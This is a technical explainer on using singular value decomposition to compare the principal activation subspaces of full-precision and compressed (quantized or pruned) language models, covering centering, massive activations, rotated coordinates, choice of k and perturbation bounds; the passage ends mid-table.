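# Comparing the principal activation subspaces of full-precision and compressed neural networks with singular value decomposition

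## What the comparison measures and why it is made

Principal subspace comparison checks whether a compressed neural network still works along the same internal directions as the full-precision original. An analyst runs both networks on the same inputs and records a given layer's outputs from each. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorization from linear algebra, then extracts the few directions that account for most of each record. A score between 0 and 1 measures how much the spaces spanned by the two sets of directions overlap. The technique works on any layered network but is of most interest for large language models, which developers often compress before deploying them.

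### Activations as a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activation for that input. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. A language model produces one activation vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit), and d is often in the thousands.

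The activation matrix A stacks the vectors for n tokens as rows, giving it n rows and d columns. Each row holds the layer's output for one token, and each column holds one coordinate's values across all the inputs. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), who introduced *SVCCA*, an early SVD-based method for comparing layers, defined a single neuron's representation as such a column.

A layer with two coordinates and three inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

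| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 2 |

SVD factors any matrix as A = U S V^T. The columns of V are the right singular directions, perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's activation space. The columns of U are the left singular directions, each a pattern across the n inputs. S holds the singular values, one for each pair of directions, in descending order.

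The columns of V are the unit eigenvectors of A^T A, which has 14 in both diagonal cells and 10 in the other two. Multiplying A^T A by (1, 1) gives (24, 24), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (4, −4). Each product is a multiple of the original vector, so both vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 24 and 4. Scaled to length one, they are v1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v2 = (1, −1)/√2. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues, √24 (about 4.90) and 2.

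Projecting each of the three rows onto v1 gives 2.83. The inputs are the same along that direction, so the first left singular direction is (1, 1, 1)/√3. Projecting the rows onto v2 gives 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the second left singular direction is (1, −1, 0)/√2, in which inputs 1 and 2 have opposite signs. SVD splits A into the sum of two simpler tables, one with a 2 in every cell and the other with the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0).

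The squared singular values, 24 and 4, add up to 28, as do the squares of the six entries in the table. This total is the spectral energy, and v1 accounts for 24/28 of it, or 86 percent. An analyst who kept only one direction would describe the layer by the line through (1, 1). In general, the principal subspace is the span of the first k right singular directions. The comparison uses subspaces because the decomposition does not fully determine individual directions. v1 and its matching left singular direction can both change sign without changing the product, and directions with equal singular values can rotate freely among themselves.

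Principal component analysis (PCA), the better-known method from statistics, is the same computation after subtracting the mean row from every row. In *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, Kim and You (2023) explain that once the data have mean zero, A^T A divided by n − 1 is the covariance matrix, so its eigenvectors are the right singular directions. Centering can change the result a good deal. In the example, the mean row is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so v2 now holds all of the energy. The direction that came first without centering was the direction of the layer's average response. Kim and You prove that the first right singular direction approaches the mean direction whenever the mean is large enough relative to the spread of the data.

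Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, illustrates the usual intuition for PCA with a ball on a spring that moves back and forth along a line. Three badly placed cameras film the ball, each recording two coordinates. Ten minutes of film at 120 frames a second yields 72,000 samples of six numbers, from which PCA recovers the direction of the ball's motion. Shlens states that this depends on the assumption that the directions of largest variance contain the dynamics of interest. The assumption is reasonable for a spring but needs separate evidence for a layer of a language model.

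### Ways of compressing a network

Quantization means storing a network's numbers, primarily its weights, with fewer bits. Weights are the multipliers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards. A format with b bits can distinguish 2^b values, which is 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8, 16 at 4 and 4 at 2. In work on language models, "full precision" usually means 16 bits, as in Singh and Sajjad (2025), *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage for the weights to roughly a quarter.

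The simplest scheme is round-to-nearest, which Duan (2026) applied to two small language models in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. For the weights that feed each output, it divides the largest absolute value by the highest available whole number to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 0.7, then at 4 bits the highest whole number is 7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits the highest whole number is 127, and the same weight becomes about 0.2315. At 2 bits the step is 0.7, and the weight becomes 0. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods of post-training quantization (quantizing a finished model without full retraining), do more to limit the resulting error.

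Weight-only quantization leaves the activations in a higher-precision format, but their values still change because the weights have changed, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Activation quantization rounds the layer outputs too. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the dynamic variant, which rounds the weights in advance and the activations while the model runs.

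Pruning removes weights instead of storing them less precisely. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position; magnitude pruning, for example, zeroes the smallest ones. Structured pruning removes whole components. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) covers structured pruning in mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which are active for any token, so a developer can remove entire experts.

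### What accuracy and perplexity leave open

Developers mostly judge a compressed model by its outputs. Accuracy is the share of test questions that it answers correctly. Perplexity measures how well it predicts running text. In the notation of *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), for a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_<t) ),

where p(w_t | w_<t) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the ones before it. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

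Compression can change which questions a model gets right without changing its accuracy, because newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline from public records of individual test answers. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The median share of questions that switched between correct and incorrect was about five times the median change in accuracy.

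Perplexity has a different weakness in that it reduces everything to one number. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports that GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ on general text but did worse on every financial question-answering task that involved numbers. Perplexity and accuracy also need not move together. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy depends on which option the model ranks first, while perplexity depends on the absolute probabilities. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between the two under compression ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

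More careful scoring, such as counting changed answers and testing many tasks, would fix much of this. But scoring outputs can't directly show whether the compressed model reaches its answers through the same internal directions as the original. Duan notes that this "is rarely tested".

There is some evidence that a network's outputs can stay stable while its internals change. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared image classifiers before and after quantization, using two methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a decision. It concluded that accuracy is not a reliable sign that these explanations stay the same. Duan examined language models with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation vector into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, 7-bit rounding improved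 perplexity by 5.6 percent. Yet for 18.7 percent of the active features, the correlation between their values before and after rounding fell to 0.9 or below. This result comes from one layer of one fairly small model under the crudest rounding scheme, so it shows that outputs and internals can diverge but provides little evidence of how often they do.

Other internal measurements show less change. Singh and Sajjad counted "dead" neurons, those whose output stays at or near zero for every input, and found that compression had almost no effect on their number. In the first layer they examined of OPT-6.7B, 23.35 percent were dead at 16 bits and 23.43 percent at 4 bits. But the number of inactive neurons could stay constant while the active ones changed what they respond to, so comparing directions addresses the question more directly.

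The comparison matters in practice because researchers usually build interpretability tools on the full-precision model, while users often run a quantized one. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether a sentence is true, by taking the dot product of an activation vector with one fixed direction. If compression has moved the relevant signal into other directions, the probe will still produce outputs, but they will be wrong. The same problem could also affect sparse autoencoders and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) examines the use of sparse autoencoders on compressed models. Duan notes that some safety audits also rely on features from full-precision models.

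### The procedure in outline

1. Run the full-precision and the compressed model on the same inputs, and record the activations of the same layer at the same token positions. This gives two activation matrices whose rows and columns correspond.
2. Decide whether to subtract the mean row from each matrix, then compute the SVD of both.
3. Choose k, commonly by asking how many directions it takes to hold some large share of the spectral energy, and keep the first k right singular directions of each model.
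4. Compute the overlap score from the angles between the two k-dimensional subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal.
5. Judge the score against two reference values: the overlap of two random subspaces of the same size, and the similarity between two estimates made from separate halves of the data in a single model.
6. Test separately whether the compressed model uses the shared directions in the same way, for instance by intervening on them and watching the output.

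People often want to draw two conclusions from a high score. One is that the compressed layer's activations still lie mostly in the same subspace as the full-precision layer's. The other is that the directions have kept their meaning, so that a given direction still carries the same information about the input and later layers still use it in the same way. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the score to quantized language models in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* and called the directions "semantic", which assumes the second conclusion.

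The three-row example shows that these claims are different. Suppose compression made the layer swap its outputs for inputs 1 and 2, so that the rows became (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). If we subtract the mean and keep one direction, both versions give v2, up to an arbitrary sign. The overlap score is exactly 1 because it depends only on V, and the swap changes only U. But input 1 has moved from 1.41 to −1.41 along v2, so any later layer that relied on v2 to tell the two inputs apart would mistake each for the other.

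## Collecting activations that can be compared

SVD returns k directions for any table of numbers, so whether two sets of directions can be compared depends on how the analyst collected the activations. The analyst chooses the input text and where in the network to record, and decides how to handle the mean, a handful of extremely large values, and the coordinates in which each model stores its activations.

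### The same tokens for both models

Both models have to process the same tokens in the same order. A language model appends each token it generates to its input, so if each model generated its own text, their inputs would differ after the first token where their outputs differed. Row 200 might then come from the word "Paris" in one matrix and from a comma in the other. The analyst avoids this by feeding both models a fixed text and recording the activations without generating new tokens. To study generated text, the analyst can have the full-precision model generate a passage once and then feed that passage to both models.

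Zhou and colleagues built their inputs from templates such as "The capital of [X] is". Their main analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, uses the 2,116 of 7,777 prompts that the full-precision model completed correctly and the 4-bit model did not. That selection suits a study of failures, but the resulting subspace describes the layer's response to short factual prompts like these. The layer might use other directions on computer code or long conversations.

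Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues (2026), in *PLoQ*, measured how much the directions depend on the text, using Llama-3.2-1B and 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens each from Wikipedia articles. They computed a common set of directions from 64 other passages and, in the parts of the layer with 2,048 coordinates, set aside the leading 224. In the remaining 1,824 dimensions, they computed the top 32 right singular directions of each prompt's first 512 tokens and compared them across prompts.

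| Where they recorded | Overlap of two prompts | Overlap of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Input to attention | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Input to attention's output projection | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Input to the MLP | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Input to the MLP's down-projection | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The random values match the chance level of 32/1,824, or about 1.8 percent. The down-projection, the last weight matrix in a layer, has a lower chance level because its input is wider, with 8,192 coordinates.

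Two prompts share more of their principal subspaces than the few percent measured, because that figure covers only what remains after the common directions are removed. The leading eighth of the common directions held between 60 and 81 percent of the spectral energy of new prompts. Estimating 32 directions from only 512 tokens probably causes some of the low overlap, but noise can't explain all of it. In a test with longer prompts, Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted 32 directions to a quarter of a prompt's tokens. Those directions held 19 to 36 percent of the remaining energy in the other tokens, compared with 5 to 27 percent for 32 common directions.

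The leading directions are therefore fairly general, while later ones depend more on the particular text. A comparison with a large k includes many of these later directions, so it needs inputs from many documents if its result is to apply to other text. Directions also change within a document. Tahmasebi and colleagues got better results from tokens spread over the whole prompt than from the same number of tokens at its start, which is a reason not to build A from opening passages alone.

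### Where in the layer, and at which token

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole network. An analyst can record the residual stream after a layer, or the output of either block before the addition.

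The residual stream still contains what earlier layers added, so its principal subspace can stay much the same even when the current block's output has changed substantially. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2-bit model using centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between activation matrices. Layer outputs kept some resemblance to the original, while the attention and MLP outputs kept almost none. They attribute the difference to the residual connections. The residual stream is therefore better for studying what later layers receive, and block outputs are better for checking whether a given block still works as before.

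Neither site shows where an error began, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. A low overlap at layer 20 may come from a much earlier layer. To test one layer by itself, the analyst can feed the compressed layer the full-precision model's activations and compare its output with that of the full-precision layer.

The analyst must also decide which tokens supply the rows. Zhou and colleagues took one row per prompt, at the last token of the subject ("France" in "The capital of France is"), because earlier research had identified that position as critical for recalling facts. A fixed position makes the rows comparable in function, but it yields few of them, and some may be duplicates. In a model of this type, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two of their templates, "[X] was born in" and "[X] is a citizen of", would therefore give identical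 rows for the same person, because they differ only after the name.

Using all tokens gives far more rows, but it mixes names, punctuation and sentence openings in a single subspace. It also includes the first token of every text, which can dominate the SVD.

### Subtracting the mean

In the three-row example, the uncentered SVD spent its first direction on the layer's average response. Two models and two inputs are enough to show what this can do to a comparison:

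| | Full-precision model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| Input 2 | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |

The mean row is (10, 0, 0) in both models. The inputs differ only in coordinate 2 in the full-precision model and only in coordinate 3 in the compressed one. Without centering, the first right singular direction of both is (1, 0, 0), the direction of the shared mean. It accounts for 200 of the 202 units of spectral energy in each model, and the overlap for k = 1 is exactly 1. After centering, the first directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the overlap is 0.

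Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, give a formula that connects the mean row μ to the SVD. In the notation used here,

μ = (1/√n) Σ s_i β_i v_i,

where s_i is the i-th singular value, v_i is the i-th right singular direction, and β_i is the dot product of the i-th left singular direction with the constant pattern (1, …, 1)/√n. A direction contributes heavily to the mean if its singular value is large and most inputs have the same sign along it. For the three-row example, s_1 = √24, β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 0, which gives back the mean row (2, 2).

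Real activations can come close to this extreme. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the cosine between the mean activation and the first right singular direction approached 0.99 in a deep layer late in training. Nearly every token's activation had a positive cosine with the mean, while the signs along the second direction were mixed.

Centering discards information too. Suppose the compressed rows were (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10). The centered overlap with the full-precision model would be 1, even though the average response had moved from coordinate 1 to coordinate 3, which would affect later layers. Reporting the centered overlap score with the cosine between the two mean rows covers both cases. The formula Zhou and colleagues give for their directions factors A without centering it, while CKA centers by definition. Their two measures therefore treat the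 mean differently, and a gap between them need not come from compression.

### Massive activations

Some language models produce a few values that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, in a few coordinates and at a few token positions. Sun and colleagues described these "massive activations" in 2024 and found that they can be mostly independent of the input and that they draw attention toward the tokens where they occur. Several later works measured their effect on the SVD. One of these, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 at most in Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds.

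*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component held between 70 percent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. These figures come from centered data, so subtracting the mean had not kept one component from dominating.

Centering removes an offset that all tokens share, like the one that Cao and colleagues studied, but it hardly affects a spike at one token. Suppose that one coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and 0 at all the others. Its mean is 1, so centering reduces the energy in that coordinate from 1,000,000 to 999,000, or by 0.1%.

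The spike also dominates the first singular direction. The squared first singular value is the largest energy that any single direction can hold. Let x_0 be the row of the massive token. The direction of x_0 holds |x_0|² plus whatever the other rows contribute along it. If c is |x_0|² divided by the sum of the other rows' squared lengths, the first singular direction holds at least c/(1 + c) of the spectral energy, which is about 91 percent for c = 10. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves results of this kind and concludes that the first singular value should dominate when c is large or when the other rows point in a similar direction to x_0.

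This direction depends little on the content of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the massive token's activation keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and across the layers after it emerges. If a compressed model reproduces the spike, an overlap score with k = 1 will be close to 1 even if all the other directions have changed. With k = 50, the shared spike adds only 1/50, or 0.02, to the score.

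The distortion of energy shares is more serious because analysts use these shares to choose k. Suppose the first direction holds 97 percent of the energy and the first 50 together hold 98 percent. The other 49 directions then hold one of the remaining three percentage points, so the subspace looks almost complete but misses two thirds of the energy outside the first direction. Delisle and Tan found the same problem in sparse autoencoders. Theirs explained 99.96 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 67 percent of the variance outside the first component.

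Analysts have several ways to deal with this:

- Drop the first token of every text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that this cut the first component's share from 97 percent to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent, so the analyst has to check the result for each model.
- Project out the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed it from the activations before training their autoencoders. For a comparison of two models, it makes sense to take the direction from the full-precision model, remove it from both matrices, and report separately how well the two models agree on it.
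- Rescale each row to length one, so that every token counts equally. This has some justification in the residual stream, because, as Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026), in *ConQuR*, explain, models typically normalize the stream before each block uses it.
- Rescale each coordinate, for example by its standard deviation in the full-precision model. The factors must be the same for both models, or the rescaling will itself create a difference.

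Each option changes what the score measures, so it is safest to report the score both with and without the correction. The first option may also explain an apparent conflict between two results. *Model Internal Sleuthing* lists Llama-3-8B among the models without very large values, while Delisle and Tan find that a single component dominates in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. These results would be consistent if *Model Internal Sleuthing* had left the start-of-text token out of its sample.

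Collecting activations at a fixed token position usually avoids the first token. But in a model like Qwen3-4B, which adds no start marker to its input, a one-token subject at the beginning of "[X] was born in" would be the first token.

### A shared coordinate system

A right singular direction is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate, and the overlap score compares two such lists entry by entry. This comparison makes sense only if each coordinate has the same role in both models. Several newer quantization methods don't meet this condition, but weight-only rounding with GPTQ, the main method in Zhou and colleagues' study, does because it changes the values of the weights without changing the network's layout.

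These methods rotate the activations before rounding them. A few large coordinates force a coarse rounding step on all the others, and a rotation spreads their magnitude over every coordinate. QuaRot uses fixed Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value, while SpinQuant learns its rotations from data. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, so that R R^T is the identity. For a layer that multiplies A by the weights W,

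A W^T = A (R R^T) W^T = (A R)(W R)^T.

If the developer stores W R in place of W and arranges for the previous layer to output A R, the result is unchanged.

The rows in the three-row example were (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Let R have the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The rotated rows are then (2.83, 1.41), (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 0). Suppose the next layer has a single output with weights (1, 0), which copies coordinate 1 and gives 3, 1 and 2. The rotated weights, (0.71, 0.71), give the same outputs on the rotated rows. But the rotation changes the first right singular direction from (1, 1)/√2 to (1, 0). The squared cosine between the two is 0.5, which is the chance level for one direction in two dimensions.

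Thrash and colleagues describe how this extends to a whole network. The residual stream runs through every layer, so all layers must use the same rotation. The developer merges this rotation into the weights that take input from the stream and those that add to it. The normalization step doesn't interfere, because it depends only on a vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Its learned scale factors would interfere, so the developer first merges them into the neighbouring weights.

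Rotating the activations A by an orthogonal matrix R gives the SVD A R = U S (R^T V)^T. The singular values and left singular directions stay the same, but each right singular direction v becomes R^T v. The residual stream in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so with k = 50 and a random rotation, the expected overlap with the original subspace is 50/4,096, or about 1.2 percent. Comparing the subspaces without undoing the rotation would wrongly suggest that the model had lost its principal subspace, even if no weights had been rounded.

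#### Undoing the rotation

When R is known, the analyst can recover the original coordinates exactly by multiplying the recorded matrix by R^T. The difficulty is knowing which R applies at which site. In the scheme that Thrash and colleagues use, the residual stream has one rotation, each attention block has another of its own, and additional Hadamard transforms run during inference. One of these transforms runs just before the down-projection, where the input is the elementwise product of two other outputs. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that no weight matrix can absorb a general rotation of such a product. The analyst can get the original coordinates directly by recording this input before the transform.

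In *ReSpinQuant*, Kim, Wee and colleagues (2026) go further and give the attention block and the MLP in every layer their own rotations of the residual stream, so each site needs its own inverse. They found that the learned rotations stay close to the Hadamard matrix that training started from. Neighbouring layers of such a model therefore use nearly the same coordinates, but every layer's coordinates are far from those of the original model.

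Scaling causes a similar but milder problem. SmoothQuant, for instance, rescales individual coordinates to shift some of the rounding difficulty from activations to weights. The analyst has to undo this rescaling, along with any normalization scales that the developer merged into the weights.

Running the whole comparison on the rotated model before quantizing it catches most mistakes here. If the rotation preserves the function exactly, the overlap with the original should be 1 up to numerical error, and a lower overlap means that a rotation or scale factor has not been removed. ReSpinQuant is an exception because it approximates part of its rotation to save computation.

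#### Models with fewer coordinates

Structured pruning raises a different problem because it can change d. If the pruned layer has fewer than the original d coordinates, its right singular directions also have fewer coordinates than the original layer's, and the score is undefined. Whether d changes depends on the site. Removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model does not change the width of the residual stream, but removing neurons inside an MLP narrows the input to its down-projection.

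If pruning only deleted coordinates, the analyst can put the surviving columns back in their original positions and fill the rest with zeros. The overlap then cannot reach 1 if the full-precision subspace uses the deleted coordinates. Its maximum is the sum of the squared entries of V_k (the first k right singular directions) in the surviving coordinates, divided by k. For example, suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the original subspace and pruning deletes coordinate 2. The maximum overlap is then 0.5, so an overlap of 0.45 would be close to the best possible.

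#### Fitting an alignment, or comparing patterns across inputs

If the analyst has a compressed model but no record of its rotations, they can estimate one by finding the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of A_q R − A_fp, where A_q and A_fp are the compressed and full-precision activations. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Thrash and colleagues solve repeatedly to calibrate their own rotations. Its closed-form solution is R = P Q^T, where P Σ Q^T is the SVD of A_q^T A_fp.

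The analyst must fit R on different inputs from those used for the score. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, and with fewer rows than coordinates it can map the space spanned by one model's rows exactly onto the other's, even if the models have nothing in common. Even with separate data, the aligned score only tests whether some fixed rotation relates the two models, so it cannot detect a rotation that the compression introduced. A probe built on the original model would fail after such a rotation unless someone applied the same alignment to it.

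The remaining option is to compare left singular directions. These have n entries in both models regardless of d. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change them, but rescaling individual coordinates does. The comparison requires the rows of the two matrices to correspond exactly. It also measures something different, how similarly the two models distinguish the inputs, as do SVCCA and CKA.

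## Choosing how many directions to keep

The SVD of activations from a layer with 4,096 coordinates can return 4,096 right singular directions, and the analyst has to choose the number, k, to include in the principal subspace. The same two models can get a perfect overlap score at one value of k and a much lower score at the next.

### The energy rule

Most analysts choose k by the share of the spectral energy that the first k directions hold:

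e_k = (s_1² + … + s_k²) / (s_1² + … + s_r²),

where s_i is the i-th singular value and r is the number of singular values. They set a threshold, such as 90 percent, and take the smallest k for which e_k reaches it. Projecting the rows of A onto the first k right singular directions loses exactly 1 − e_k of the energy, and no other set of k directions loses less.

Suppose a layer has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1. They add up to 18, and their squares (100, 25, 4 and 1) add up to 130.

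| k | Share of the squared values | Share of the unsquared values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

A 90 percent threshold gives k = 2 on the squared singular values and k = 3 on the unsquared ones. Only the squared values measure energy (or variance, if the data have mean zero). The two are easy to confuse because SVD software returns singular values, while PCA software often returns eigenvalues, which are already squares. Squaring the eigenvalues again would put 94 percent of the total in the first direction and give k = 1. A write-up should state which quantity the threshold applies to.

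Published thresholds vary. Zhou and colleagues used k = 50 at every layer and report that this captures more than 90 percent of the spectral energy. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, used 95 percent of the variance to compare layers within a model. Raghu and colleagues kept 99 percent in SVCCA, and Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, give 99 percent as an example. These numbers are mostly conventions, though *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a 95 percent threshold accounts well for the low-dimensional subspaces found in its experiments.

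### When one direction holds most of the energy

When the top k directions capture a high share of the energy, a single direction can account for most of it, as happens with massive activations. If that direction holds 90 percent of the energy, it meets a 90 percent threshold by itself, so with k = 50 the threshold doesn't constrain the other 49 directions.

The useful figure is the share of the energy outside the first component that the subspace misses, (1 − e_k)/(1 − e_1). Delisle and Tan derive nearly the same relation for sparse autoencoders. They call 1/(1 − e_1) the dominance factor. Multiplying the unexplained share of the total variance by this factor gives approximately the unexplained share outside the first component. The factor was about 890 for their Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the first component held 96.9 percent of the variance, it is about 32. A subspace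 that captures 99 percent of the total variance in that model would therefore miss 32 percent of the variance outside the first component. Capturing 90 percent of the variance outside that component would require an overall threshold of 99.7 percent.

The dominant direction can also be the mean, as in the uncentered embeddings that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) studies. Zhou and colleagues' activations are also uncentered, so the same could be true of them, and the first direction's share would show how much of their 90 percent comes from that direction. In general, an analyst should report e_1 along with e_k, or remove the dominant direction and apply the threshold to what remains.

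### Gaps between singular values

An energy threshold can also place the cutoff between two nearly equal singular values, s_k and s_(k+1). A tiny change in the activations can then reverse their order, so that one direction replaces another in the subspace.

In this example, a layer has six coordinates, but the inputs use only the first four. In the full-precision model, the right singular directions are the coordinate axes, with singular values 10, 5, 1.01 and 0.99 along the first four. Compression lowers the value along coordinate 3 to 0.99, raises the value along coordinate 4 to 1.01, and changes nothing else. The error matrix's energy is less than 0.001% of the activations' energy.

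At k = 3, the full-precision subspace contains coordinates 1, 2 and 3, while the compressed one contains coordinates 1, 2 and 4. They share two directions and their third directions are perpendicular, so the overlap is 2/3. At k = 2 and k = 4, the subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1. The first two directions hold 98.4 percent of the energy and the first three hold 99.2 percent, so a 99 percent threshold selects k = 3, the only one of these three values that gives a misleading result.

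#### The theorems of Davis and Kahan and of Wedin

Two classical theorems relate this instability to the size of the gap. Davis and Kahan proved theirs in 1970 for symmetric matrices, such as a covariance matrix. Wedin extended the result to the singular directions of rectangular matrices in 1972, which makes his version the one that applies directly to activation matrices. In the simple form that *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) gives,

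sin θ_max ≤ ‖E‖ / (s_k − ŝ_(k+1)).

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two k-dimensional subspaces, ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the error matrix, and ŝ_(k+1) is the (k+1)-th singular value of the compressed model's activations. The formula requires a positive denominator. In words, the sine of the largest angle is at most the size of the perturbation divided by the gap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) informally interprets the perturbation in the Davis–Kahan version as noise and the gap as the strength of the signal.

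In the six-coordinate example, ‖E‖ is 0.02:

| k | Energy share | Gap | Bound on sin θ_max | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 5 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.4% | 3.99 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 |

The bound at k = 3 doesn't restrict the largest angle, because it is at least 1 and no sine exceeds 1. At k = 2, it limits the largest angle to about 0.3 degrees. The overlap score averages squared cosines, so it is at least 1 − sin² θ_max. A bound of 0.1 on sin θ_max therefore guarantees an overlap of at least 0.99.

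Wedin's gap mixes singular values from both models, so the analyst can compute it only after compressing. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced it with a gap in one matrix alone. For covariance matrices C and Ĉ of the full-precision and compressed activations, their result implies

sin θ_max ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_k − λ_(k+1)),

where λ_i is the i-th eigenvalue of C. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it in this form. With this version, the analyst can look for a wide gap in the full-precision spectrum and fix k before compressing anything. The cost is the factor of 2, which Yu and colleagues show to be unavoidable. In their example, a matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the perturbation changes them to just under 2 and exactly 2. The leading direction turns by 90 degrees although the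 perturbation is only slightly larger than half the gap.

#### How far the bounds help with language models

When one of these bounds is small, the overlap must be high, but a large bound doesn't mean that the subspace has moved. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that Wedin's bound becomes loose or uninformative unless the gap is comparable to the noise.

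This is a serious limitation in a wide layer. The gaps between 4,096 singular values can't add up to more than the largest value, so the average gap is at most 1/4,095 of it, or about 0.024 percent. The spectrum can also have a long tail. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) analysed ten million activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that every singular value in the residual stream was more than 1 percent of the largest. With so many values in a limited range, the theorems will rarely guarantee much except at the few largest gaps.

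Newer results give better bounds under extra assumptions. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) improves the bound when the perturbation is uncorrelated with the original matrix, and *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* does so for random noise. Rounding errors depend on the weights and the inputs, so an analyst would have to check these assumptions before using either result.

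A single near-tie between singular values affects the score less as k grows. Swapping one direction for a perpendicular one lowers the score by 1/k, which is 0.33 at k = 3 and 0.02 at k = 50. Where the spectrum is flat, however, an error can mix many directions from either side of the cutoff, and the score can fall well below 1 even if the compressed activations are close to the originals.

### Rules without an energy threshold

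Several measures summarize the whole spectrum as one number of dimensions, which an analyst could round and use as k. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, first converts the singular values to shares p_i that add up to 1. It is then

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It equals 1 if one direction has everything and d if all d directions are equal. The participation ratio, (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², has the same two extremes but uses the eigenvalues λ_i = s_i². The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the first direction, or 1/e_1.

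Papers that credit Roy and Vetterli don't all compute the same effective rank. Wang and colleagues use unsquared singular values, as does *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses covariance eigenvalues, which correspond to squared singular values. The two versions can differ greatly. If one direction in a layer of 4,096 coordinates holds 90 percent of the energy and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 3,400 with unsquared values and about 3.2 with squared ones.

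| Measure | Singular values 10, 5, 2, 1 | One direction with 90% of the energy |
|---|---|---|
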